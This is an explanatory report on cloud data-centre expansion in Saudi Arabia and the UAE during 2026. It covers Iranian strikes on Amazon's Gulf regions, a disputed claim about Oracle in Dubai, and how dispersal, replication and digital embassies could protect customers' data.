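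Microsoft missed, or very nearly missed, its most recent target for opening its first Saudi region. In February, Microsoft (2026) said customers could use the region from the fourth quarter, and in August Microsoft (2026) narrowed this to November. On 28 November the company's list of regions still marked it as "coming soon", according to iFynx's *Is Azure available in Saudi Arabia?* (2026, in Arabic). iFynx, a software company with clients in the Gulf, points out that such lists often change only on opening day, so the label doesn't prove a serious delay. An opening in December would still meet the February promise.

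| Company | Saudi cloud region | Status on 28 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Jeddah and Riyadh | Open since 2020 and 2024 |
| Google | Dammam | Open since November 2023 |
| Microsoft | Dammam | "Coming soon"; promised for November |
| Amazon | Three data centre zones | Due in December |

Amazon announced its Saudi region in March 2024, with a planned investment of more than $5.3 billion, so the December opening mainly reflects what Amazon expected more than two years ago. Its decision to carry on after Iranian attacks damaged its data centres elsewhere in the Gulf is better evidence of what it expects now. Google's region gives Saudi customers another choice, though local buyers have to go through a reseller, CNTXT.

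Four competing companies are unlikely to invest in a market without customers, but their decisions are not independent of one another. A cloud company may open a region mainly because its rivals have one and it fears losing international customers that want the same supplier everywhere. The new regions will also give Saudi customers more alternatives to Oracle, so Oracle's sites could fill slowly even if total demand rises quickly.

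### Could the Gulf build more than it needs?

Bardsley (2026) reports in *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* that some analysts expect demand to level out in the coming years. The risk is greater in the Gulf than in the United States because the Gulf's population is small and its plans are large.

By a rough calculation, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have about 1.4 per cent of the world's AI users. The world has about 5.3 billion people of working age, and 18.8 per cent of them, or about a billion, use AI. The UAE probably has six or seven million of these users and Saudi Arabia seven or eight million. Analysys Mason put the world's AI data centre capacity at just under 25 GW in December 2025 and expects about 100 GW by 2030. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be about 0.8 per cent of the current figure, which is close to the UAE's share of users. The full 5 GW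 Abu Dhabi campus would be 5 per cent of the 2030 figure, several times the two countries' combined share of users.

Users in rich countries probably need more computing than average, so national income may be a fairer measure. The six GCC states produce about 2 per cent of the world's economic output. Analysys Mason expects their share of AI capacity to roughly match this, which would mean about 2 GW by 2030. That is less than half the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus, before counting anything in Saudi Arabia. Either much of the announced capacity will not be running by then, or most of it will have to serve users outside the Gulf.

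Alexander argues that the Gulf states stand to gain more clearly from AI than most countries because it could reduce their reliance on low-skilled foreign labour. That would be a reason to expect unusually heavy local use. The argument is plausible for call centres and clerical work, but less convincing for construction and domestic service, which employ many of the region's migrants and would take robots as well as language models to automate.

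The main response to doubts about local demand is that Gulf data centres can serve customers abroad. G42's chief executive has said that the UAE aims to export AI services, much as it exports oil. This makes technical sense because a company can train a model anywhere with enough power and chips, then send the finished model over a cable. Distance matters more when a model is answering users' questions, but India and East Africa are close enough to the Gulf that users there would barely notice the delay.

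There are some signs of foreign interest. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE. In October, HUMAIN and the data centre developer DataVolt joined with Nebius, an Amsterdam-based AI cloud company, to plan a giant campus at NEOM, according to TradeArabia. Nebius sells computing internationally, so it could bring customers that Saudi Arabia lacks. But OpenAI has cut back its Stargate plans outside the United States, and the NEOM campus is still only planned, at a site where Oracle has been promising a cloud region since 2021.

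Demand from neighbouring countries is also low so far. AI use was 24.2 per cent in Oman and 13.4 per cent in Egypt in the second half of 2025, according to Middle East AI News. These markets could grow a great deal, but many of their governments may insist on keeping sensitive data within their borders, as the Gulf states do. Such laws secure local customers for a data centre in Riyadh, but they could also prevent it from serving customers in other countries.

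Foreign customers can also go elsewhere. A Saudi bank that must keep its records in the kingdom has to accept the risks of being there, while an American AI company can train its next model in Texas. Local demand will therefore probably keep Oracle's ordinary cloud regions busy, particularly since the company opens them small and adds machines as customers arrive. Stargate UAE is a much bigger risk because it depends on customers who can choose somewhere farther from Iran.

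## What did the Iran war do to data centres in the Gulf?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched joint strikes on Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. Within hours Iran began attacking Gulf states that host American forces, including the UAE.

In the first days of the war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon has confirmed this, and in September it told customers that it could not recover some of their data. Iran also claims to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai denies it, Oracle does not appear to have commented, and no public evidence settles the matter.

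### The March strikes on Amazon

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. Its first notices about the attacks were vague. On 1 March it reported that "objects" had struck a UAE data centre, "creating sparks and fire", and that the fire department had shut off the power, according to 404 Media. It blamed the trouble in Bahrain on a "localized power issue". On the evening of 2 March, US time, it first acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE sites and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

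The full notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), lists structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, claimed responsibility. It said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

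Published accounts disagree about the timing. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, puts the UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March and the Bahrain damage on the same morning. But Amazon put the first UAE strike at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4.30 p.m. in the UAE, so RUSI may have mistaken Pacific time for local time. The trouble in Bahrain began about 17 hours later, at around 9 a.m. local time on 2 March, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), the incident log of a networking company that uses AWS.

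Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that back one another up. The damage spread so widely because the attacks took out two of the UAE region's three zones at once, which broke standard recovery plans, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The third zone kept running, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the other two.

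Customers in both regions had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the website for managing their systems. People in the UAE noticed quickly because the problems affected banking and payment services. Amazon recovered part of its file storage in the UAE by changing its software. Customers could soon save and open new files, but full access to older files depended on repairing the damaged sites.

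### How "at least a day" became more than six months

Early reports of about a day's disruption go back to Amazon's notices about Bahrain, which Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces. Amazon first expected recovery there to take "many hours", and then "at least a day". The second estimate was a minimum for a single zone, and Amazon gave it before publicly mentioning drones. Alkira then repeated it in a log entry covering both Bahrain and the UAE, which made it look like a forecast for both.

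Amazon's later notices are much gloomier.

| Date of notice (US time) | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Two of three zones badly impaired; recovery "prolonged" | One zone down; "at least a day", later "prolonged" |
| 30 April | Cannot reliably support customers; repairs to take several months | Unavailable; repairs to take several months |
| 15 September | Amazon cannot restore data held only in one zone; work continues on the other two | Amazon cannot restore data held only in this region; next update in early 2027 |

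The April date comes from Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Both regions were therefore still disrupted in September, more than six months after the first strikes. The early estimate of a one-day outage at Amazon was wrong.

Pingoru, an automatic outage tracker, is also misleading. It marks the incident as "resolved" on 21 April, after 49 days, but nine days later Amazon told customers to expect several more months of repairs. Amazon may have moved or replaced the notice that Pingoru was following.

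Bahrain fared worse than the UAE because it lost a second zone. Alkira logged problems there on 24 March. The same day, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cited a Reuters report that drone activity had disrupted the region for the second time that month. Amazon dates the disruption of the second zone to April, so the zone may have had problems in March and failed completely some days later. After that, customers could not move their systems out. The database company MongoDB warned its users in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that data held only in Bahrain had no recovery option.

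The September notice lists as affected the UAE zone that had "continued to operate normally" in early March. Amazon does not explain what changed. It says it is replacing the damaged equipment there and will give an update "in the coming months".

Amazon says most customers got their systems running again elsewhere, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It has not published how many lost data. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first zone's failure and the second's, and Amazon had been urging them from the start to leave. Customers who waited for repairs, or who were not allowed to move their data abroad, probably lost the most.

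### Did Iran hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai?

Oracle was on Iran's lists of targets early in the war. After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Oracle, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, according to RUSI. On 31 March the IRGC threatened the facilities of 18 companies, accusing the companies of providing targeting data for assassinations of Iranians.

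bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) gives all 18 names. They include Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, but also the bank JP Morgan, the carmaker Tesla and the aircraft maker Boeing. The list is usually described as one of American companies, though G42 is Emirati. Four of the six Stargate UAE partners are on it: G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Amazon isn't, even though Iran had already damaged its data centres and would claim another attack on them two days later. So a company's absence from the list offered it little protection.

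On 2 April the IRGC claimed on X that it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. Tasnim said the Amazon site had been "destroyed". bne IntelliNews could not verify either claim, and neither company immediately commented. Dubai's government media office called the Oracle report "fake news" and denied that the IRGC had launched or attempted such an attack (Ata and Hilotin, *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*).

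Two days later the same office confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of an Oracle building in Dubai, causing no injuries, as reported in The Tribune's *UAE*. This was a separate event from the one the IRGC had claimed, and the building may well contain offices rather than a data centre. Later accounts could easily combine the two stories into a confirmed strike on Oracle's cloud, which neither establishes.

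How much is Dubai's denial worth? Less than an official statement normally would be, because the investigative group Bellingcat found that authorities in the UAE had understated several other attacks. In *The War You’re Not Allowed to See* (2026) it compared official statements with videos and satellite images:

- On 3 March, officials in Fujairah blamed a fire at the oil port on debris from a successful interception. A video appears to show a drone reaching the port intact, and satellite images show at least three destroyed storage tanks.
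- Dubai's media office described a "limited" fire at the Burj Al Arab hotel, caused by shrapnel. Footage shows flames covering about eight floors.
- When Dubai's airport suspended operations on 7 March, the media office did not mention a strike. Bellingcat verified footage of a drone hitting the ground next to a terminal building.

Bellingcat published its findings on 2 April, the day of the Oracle claim, but did not examine that claim. The findings make the denial less reliable, but they are not evidence that a drone or missile reached Oracle. They are also relevant to the 4 April incident, which officials attributed to "debris from an interception", an explanation Bellingcat found doubtful in other cases.

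The lack of published images from Dubai that April is weak evidence that no strike happened. In most cities, a missile strike on a commercial building would produce dozens of videos within the hour, but people in Dubai may have been afraid to publish any. The UAE's attorney general warned that publishing images of strikes was illegal, and police in Abu Dhabi reported just over 100 arrests on suspicion of filming incidents and sharing misleading information. Dubai Police threatened at least two years in prison for posts that contradicted official announcements.

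The IRGC is not a reliable source on its own attacks, though part of its 2 April claim later gained some support. Amazon reported in a September notice that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which fits a strike on Amazon at about that time, although Amazon gave no exact day. This makes the claim about Oracle slightly more credible, but even if the IRGC did hit Amazon, it had an obvious reason to exaggerate how many other targets it hit.

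Oracle's silence is consistent with either version. If the data centre was undamaged, Oracle would have wanted to reassure its customers, but many companies refuse to discuss the security of their sites in wartime. If it was damaged, saying so would have meant publicly contradicting the Dubai government while Oracle still had staff in the city.

Neither the claim of a strike on Oracle's Dubai region nor the denial has yet been verified. Outsiders could probably learn more from customer records than they have from either government. Companies such as Alkira and MongoDB, which had no reason to take sides, reported Amazon's failures on their status pages. Similar entries for Oracle's Dubai region on 2 April would be strong evidence of a hit. Their absence would count against serious damage but wouldn't rule out a minor strike, since Oracle planned the region with at least two data centres.

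### The threat to Stargate UAE and the truces that followed

In April Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the largest Gulf project involving Oracle. Lieutenant Colonel Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesman for Iran's military headquarters, warned in a video that Iran would target the project if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. The Straits Times reported that the video included a map purporting to show the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight".

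This was a conditional threat, unlike the IRGC's claims about Amazon and Oracle, and Iran does not appear to have carried it out. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April but did not last. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts between February and August, and both produced only temporary pauses. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but it collapsed within days, and in July President Trump declared the ceasefire "over".

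On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify the claim. It was the second time in four months that Iran had announced the destruction of an Amazon site there. The two claims could refer to different buildings, but Amazon's Bahrain region had been out of service since April, so a July strike would have caused customers little new disruption.

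A strike in July could still have made customers' data harder to recover. At the end of April, Amazon expected to restore normal operations in Bahrain within several months, but by September it had "exhausted every option" for recovering customers' remaining data there. Further damage over the summer might explain the change, or engineers may have understood the state of the machines only after inspecting them. Amazon's notice mentions damage in March and April but not in July.

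The threats became broader in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, a former IRGC commander who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened attacks on data centres, AI facilities and cables across the region if the war flared up again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). He did not name a company or a country. The article appeared on 11 October, 18 days before The National reported Oracle's expansion, so Oracle's caution about the new locations was a response to a current threat as well as the attacks in the spring.

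Peace talks have made little progress since then. Iran has set seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry much of the Gulf's oil. On 3 November, Rezaei was still calling Washington's response unconvincing, according to International Business Times' *U.S.-Iran Negotiations Hit a Snag* (2026).

In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes but had not returned to the heavy fighting of the first weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran continued to claim attacks on shipping. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Rezaei's condition for attacking data centres, a return to intense fighting, had not been met but easily could be.

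### Why did data centres become targets?

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE data centres on purpose. Iran had struck other Gulf targets quite precisely, and a data centre is a large building that its drones can easily hit. It is less clear whether Iran intended the damage in Bahrain in March, since the drone came down near Amazon's site and may have been aimed at something else. Analysts mostly disagree about the motive.

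Iran says the data centres serve the American military. In July the IRGC called Amazon's Bahrain site the "digital eye" of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* partly agrees, arguing that Gulf states made themselves targets by siding with the United States over China on AI, and that Washington then used commercial data centres for military purposes.

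There is good evidence that the US military relies on commercial clouds. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. According to Fortune (2026), several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. This dependence will probably grow. *Clouds of war*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that only commercial providers can currently handle the volume of data that modern operations produce.

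But none of this shows that the military was using the buildings Iran hit. A Pentagon program that runs on AWS might run in Virginia. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or at Defense Department bases. Moving it to Amazon's Gulf sites would need special authorisation, and Georgia Tech reported that Just Security's researchers knew of none, though one could be secret. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites handled military work, because cloud companies do not disclose which customers use which buildings and can move work between them.

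Iran also had a legal reason to give a military explanation, whether or not it was true. The laws of war protect a data centre that serves only civilians, but one that also serves an army can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Iran would struggle to meet that test, because banks and payment systems went down across the UAE and there was no known military effect.

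The main alternative explanation is economic. Gulf governments have spent years presenting their countries as safe places for foreign companies, and RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage that reputation. American technology companies are especially attractive targets because they drive the US stock market, so an attack on them also puts pressure on Trump. Soliman (2026) similarly argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that the strikes were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, a specialist on Iran, told The New Arab that Tehran hoped the companies would lobby Washington to keep their Gulf sites separate from military work.

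The threat to Stargate UAE is the best evidence for the economic explanation. The site was still under construction in April, so it could not have been helping anyone choose targets. But it was a $30 billion project backed by the UAE's national security adviser, which made threatening it a useful way to deter attacks on Iran's power plants. The IRGC's list of 18 companies also included a bank and a carmaker, which suggests that Iran was looking for prominent American companies as much as for military suppliers.

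RUSI adds a simpler possibility, that Iran wanted to disrupt ordinary life. When people in Dubai cannot use their banking apps, the war affects them even if no missile lands nearby. Iran may have wanted all of these effects, and RUSI notes that a local commander might have made the decision without orders from the leadership.

The economic explanation fits more of Iran's behaviour, and the evidence for the military one doesn't extend to the Gulf itself. Oracle would be an attractive target under either explanation, because it is one of the four companies in the Pentagon contract and a partner in Stargate UAE. Keeping military work out of its Gulf regions might strengthen its legal position, but it probably wouldn't persuade Iran not to target them.

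### Insurance and investment

Experts expect the war to raise the cost of data centres in the Gulf. Al-Mursi forecast record increases in their war-risk insurance premiums. Pascal Daher, a banking oversight academic, told The New Arab that he also expected lenders and investors to demand higher returns. Both spoke in July, days after the IRGC's latest claim, and neither gave a figure. Insurers do not appear to have published what they now charge for a Gulf data centre, so nobody outside the industry can say how much the war has added to Oracle's costs.

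Amazon's direct losses are somewhat easier to identify. It has suspended billing in the two regions while repairs continue, and it has to replace the damaged equipment in the UAE. These losses have had little effect on the company as a whole. AWS had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure. A smaller company that lost most of a region might not be able to rebuild.

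Neither Al-Mursi nor Daher expected the big cloud companies to leave, and so far they have been right. Soliman argued in May that Iran's attempt to frighten investors had failed. Since then, Microsoft's Gulf spending plan and Amazon's decision to continue with its Saudi region have been consistent with that view. But the war has led the UAE to reconsider the layout of its 5 GW campus, and Daniel Benaim, a former US diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the conflict had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states.

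Al-Mursi expects the largest change to be in location. She thinks investors will avoid coastal sites close to Iran and put more of their data centres inland, with backups in Jordan or western Saudi Arabia. That would favour Oracle's Jeddah region over its Dubai one. Jeddah and Riyadh are farther from Iran than Dubai is, but they are closer to the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. No attacks on data centres in Saudi Arabia appear to have been confirmed, but in October the Houthis claimed repeated attacks on Riyadh's international airport, one of which killed 12 people. By late November they had also repeatedly hit Saudi military sites and oil infrastructure, according to ABC News.

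## How can customers' data survive an attack?

Customers' data is most likely to survive an attack if a recent copy is stored somewhere the same attack cannot reach. For a customer in Dubai or Riyadh, that may mean storing the copy in another country, which data residency laws often forbid. Secret locations and stronger buildings make a hit less likely or less damaging, but they cannot restore data if the only copy is destroyed.

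Preserving data through an attack is easier than keeping a service running. Data survives as long as one readable copy does. A service also needs working computers and a network connection to its users, so a bank could keep every record and still be unable to take payments for days.

### Does it help to keep the locations secret?

Keeping a site's location secret probably helps small sites a little and large ones hardly at all. If Oracle rents a floor in a host partner's building, little on the outside shows whose computers are there, so an attacker who knows only the city would need inside information to find them.

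A large AI site is much harder to hide because the heavy power lines, substation and rows of cooling equipment it needs all show up on commercial satellite images. It also needs a lot of land. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) puts the minimum for a single AI training facility at 200 acres (about 0.8 square kilometres).

In April, Iran's armed forces released a map that they said showed the exact site of Stargate UAE, which was not public knowledge at the time. Reuters later confirmed the location with two people familiar with the matter. Any of the thousands of builders, engineers and suppliers who work on a project like this could reveal where it is. Oracle also cannot make the location of an older site secret again once it is known.

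Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to plan backups. A bank, for example, needs to know whether two data centres are 2 km or 40 km apart and whether they share a substation. Oracle can tell customers this in confidence, but each customer it tells could leak it.

### Stronger buildings, farther apart

In September 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, originally designed as a single site of about 26 square kilometres. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

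Officials are also considering several kinds of physical protection, and each has limits:

- Blast-resistant concrete can protect machines from fragments and near misses, but a direct hit by a large missile is another matter.
- Interceptors and electronic jamming can stop some drones and missiles. Interceptors can run out, though, and debris from a successful interception still has to land somewhere.
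- Underground halls are much harder to destroy. Their power has to come in from the surface and their heat has to go out, so a strike on the equipment above could stop the computers without harming the data.
- Backup power and cooling systems would help with that problem if they stood far enough from the main ones.

Officials are considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Such sites might suit a modest-sized data store, but the heat would make it difficult to house several gigawatts of GPUs there.

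G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This is consistent with the report, since Reuters' sources also expected the first phase to go ahead. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

Dispersal can greatly reduce the chance of losing everything in an attack. Suppose a single campus has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, and its owner replaces it with five equal sites, each with an independent 10 per cent chance. The expected loss is still 10 per cent of total capacity, but the chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). The chance of losing at least one site rises to about 41 per cent, because there are now five targets.

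The assumption that the hits are independent is the weak point. One government decides whether to attack, and it can fire at all five sites on the same night. The sites may also depend on the same power grid and the same stock of interceptors. An enemy that wants to stop a service has a strong reason to aim at the backup too. Amazon's UAE region lost two of its three zones at once in March.

Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance of an intense war, in which each site has a 50 per cent chance of destruction, and no danger otherwise. Each site's overall risk is still 10 per cent, but the chance of losing all five is now 20 per cent of 1 in 32, or 1 in 160. That is far lower than the 1 in 10 risk to a single site, but more than 600 times as high as the first calculation gave. These probabilities are invented, and nobody outside the governments concerned could supply reliable ones.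 The comparison still shows why a very small calculated risk of total loss should be doubted in a war.

Spreading data centres across several sites protects a customer's data only if more than one site holds a copy. If a ministry keeps all its records at one of the five sites, it still has a 10 per cent chance of losing them.

### How far away should the copy be?

A more distant copy of the data can survive more kinds of damage, but each change takes longer to reach it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip along a 130 km route, roughly the distance between Dubai and Abu Dhabi, takes 1.3 milliseconds. A round trip along a 5,000 km route, about enough to reach central Europe, takes 50 milliseconds. Actual delays are longer because network equipment adds time and cables rarely run straight.

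| Where the second copy is | Shortest round trip | What it should survive | What could destroy both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | Almost nothing | A broken disk or server | A fire or one missile |
| Same city, 20 km away | 0.2 ms | The loss of one building | Several strikes on the city |
| Dubai and Abu Dhabi, 130 km | 1.3 ms | The loss of either city's site | A campaign against the UAE |
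| Riyadh and Jeddah, about 900 km | 9 ms | The loss of either city's site | A campaign against Saudi Arabia |
| Another continent, 5,000 km | 50 ms | A war across the Gulf | Very little in the same war |

Oracle splits its regions into "availability domains", each consisting of one or more data centres. Different availability domains do not share power or cooling. London and Frankfurt have three each, but each of the four Gulf regions had only one in November 2025, according to Oracle's *Regions and Availability Domains*. Within each availability domain, Oracle sorts the hardware into three "fault domains", so that a customer can keep two copies of its data on separate physical machines. Oracle recommends using fault domains to protect against hardware failures and maintenance outages, which are much less disruptive than a missile strike.

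Oracle's Dubai region has a single domain, so a customer who stays within it has less separation on paper than Amazon's customers had in the UAE. The domain may include more than one building, but Oracle does not promise that the buildings have separate power.

The data centres Oracle is now adding would give customers a new safeguard if they formed a second domain in Dubai or Riyadh. More machines in the existing domain would mostly add capacity.

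For now, the main protection Oracle offers within each country is the country's other cloud region. Oracle's *Disaster Recovery Availability* lists the region pairs for Oracle Integration, a service that connects a company's applications. Abu Dhabi and Dubai back each other up, as do Riyadh and Jeddah. Both pairs stay within one country, unlike some elsewhere, such as Tokyo and Singapore. That suits customers who must keep their data in the country, and Oracle promoted its second Saudi region partly on those grounds.

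Customers do not get a second region automatically, so they should arrange one, and any database copies, long before an attack. Pay-as-you-go accounts can use only one region unless the customer asks for more. According to Oracle's *Autonomous Database Cross-Region Paired Regions*, the company offers copies of its managed database only between listed pairs of regions, and a customer who wants a different pair has to open a support ticket.

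Other Gulf governments have also chosen to keep backups in their own countries. In February 2026, weeks before the war, Qatar's communications ministry agreed with Oracle to set up a second government cloud region as a backup (MCIT, 2026). But Qatar is only about 160 km long, so an enemy that can reach one site can almost certainly reach the other.

### Should the database wait for the copy?

With synchronous copying, a change counts as complete only when both sites hold it. When a customer transfers $100, the bank's database sends the change to the second site, waits for confirmation and only then reports success. If the first site then burns down, the second still holds every change the bank has confirmed.

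Synchronous copying slows the database because each change has to wait for a round trip to the other site. If each change to an account has to finish before the next one can begin, the database could make about 770 changes a second to that account with a round trip of 1.3 milliseconds, but only 20 with a round trip of 50 milliseconds. Changes to different accounts can proceed at the same time, so a distant copy would not limit the whole bank to 20 payments a second, but it would slow down any busy shared record. Synchronous copying is therefore practical for many purposes between Dubai and Abu Dhabi, but much less so between Dubai and Europe.

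The database also needs a rule for what to do when the second site stops responding. Oracle says that in the strictest mode of its copying software, the main database shuts down rather than accept changes that no other site has confirmed. A strike on the only backup would therefore halt an undamaged main site. Oracle's *Managing Data Protection Modes* recommends at least two backup databases for this reason. A milder mode lets the main database keep running without a backup. This keeps the customer's services available, but a second strike, on the main site, could destroy everything recorded since the first.

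With asynchronous copying, the main database confirms a change immediately and sends it to the copy afterwards, which avoids the wait but leaves the copy slightly behind. Oracle's managed Autonomous Database works this way by default. According to Oracle's documentation, the lag is typically under 10 seconds for a copy in the same region and under 60 seconds for one in another region. If a whole site fails, Oracle expects a customer relying on a copy in another region to typically lose 30 to 60 seconds of changes.

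If a bank records 200 payments a second, losing 30 to 60 seconds of data would erase 6,000 to 12,000 entries. The bank could rebuild some of them from the records of shops and card networks. A hospital that lost a minute of test results might have no other record of them, although it would have far fewer entries to replace.

Oracle's software can switch to the backup automatically only when the backup is in the same region. To move from Dubai to Abu Dhabi, somebody has to notice the failure and give the order. This makes some sense, because a broken cable can look like a destroyed data centre, and if the backup took over while the original was still running, the two would soon hold conflicting records. In Oracle's tests, the switch to another region took about two minutes after the order. Attempting an orderly handover first may add up to five minutes, plus the time people take to react.

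Oracle also sells a compromise between the two methods, called Far Sync. A machine fairly close to the main database receives each change synchronously and passes it on to a distant copy. Oracle's *Active Data Guard* promises "zero data loss across any distance" if a site fails. That is plausible if only one site fails, but if an attack destroys both the main database and the nearby machine, any changes not yet sent abroad are lost, so the two should not be in the same city.

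None of these methods is enough against hackers. If an intruder deletes a million records, they will disappear from the copy too, within seconds. Recovery then depends on older backups that the intruder could not change.

### When the law keeps the copy at home

Dubai and Abu Dhabi are close enough to copy data between them quickly, but the same Iranian campaign can reach both. A UAE bank that wants its data to survive a long war needs a copy abroad, but the UAE normally requires banks to keep customer data in the country.

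In March 2026 the central bank had to relax this rule. By 10 March it had issued short-term certificates that let banks move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) had restored its digital services after a 48-hour disruption, and customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank and Emirates NBD had also had problems, The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48 hour disruption* (2026) reported. ADCB did not give the cause, so it is unclear whether the damage to Amazon's data centres was responsible. Companies affected by the Amazon outage were trying to redirect their traffic, preferably to India or Singapore, according to Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*.

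A permit to copy data abroad, if issued after an attack, helps only customers who can still read their data. Even for them, sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes more than nine days, provided nothing else uses the line. The UAE would protect data much better by allowing selected copies abroad in peacetime.

Encryption could make storing copies abroad more acceptable. A bank could encrypt its data before sending it to Singapore and keep the key in Abu Dhabi, so the foreign data centre would hold only unreadable files. The bank would then have to protect the key as carefully as the data, because the copy in Singapore would be useless if the only key was destroyed in an attack.

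### How a digital embassy works

A digital embassy is meant to settle the legal conflict by treaty. The data leaves the country, but the host state agrees not to touch it.

Estonia set the precedent for keeping backups abroad in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to store copies of important state data there. Cyberattacks had disrupted its banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007. According to e-Estonia (2020), the Estonian government chose ten data sets, including the population, land and business registers and the court system's files. e-Estonia describes them as "regularly backed up", so anything recorded since the last backup could still be lost.

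The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) bars Luxembourg officials from entering the rooms that hold Estonia's data without Estonia's approval, though it presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg's police and courts cannot search or seize the data, which counts as Estonian state archives. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal proceedings. Luxembourg must protect the premises to the same standard as its own. Three arbitrators settle any dispute the two countries cannot resolve by negotiation, and either country can leave the treaty with 24 months' notice.

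The data centre is not legally an embassy, despite its nickname. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations, did not apply to it. Estonia wanted a separate agreement because it was unclear whether a court would treat servers like a diplomatic building. Laura Kask, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. Monaco launched its own e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

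### Whose data would a Gulf embassy protect?

Saudi Arabia's main proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law, would protect other countries' data held in Saudi Arabia but not Saudi data. The communications regulator, CST, published the draft in April 2025 and took comments for a month. CST (2025) said the law would support the kingdom's position as a global digital hub.

The draft has three models. A "private" hub would be for a foreign state and operate exclusively under that state's law. In an "extended" hub, an operator such as a cloud company could host its own or its customers' work under a guest country's law. A "virtual" hub would be a shared environment where foreign legal authority applied to foreign customers' data. The last two are aimed at large AI and cloud companies, so they would suit Oracle best.

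The Saudi law was still not in force in the spring of 2026, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The law's protections also look weaker than Estonia's. *A new framework for data embassies*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that a hub's privileges would last for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type, while Estonia would have two years to move out of Luxembourg. The Saudi draft refers to the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, which could give the government grounds to intervene in a crisis.

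Since 2018, a comparable law in Bahrain has allowed foreign customers to keep data in designated data centres under their own country's law. The World Economic Forum gives Swiss law as an example. Such a law can prevent Bahraini courts from reaching the data, but it doesn't protect the data centres from drone attacks. Foreign data held only in Amazon's Bahrain region would have been as difficult to recover as local data.

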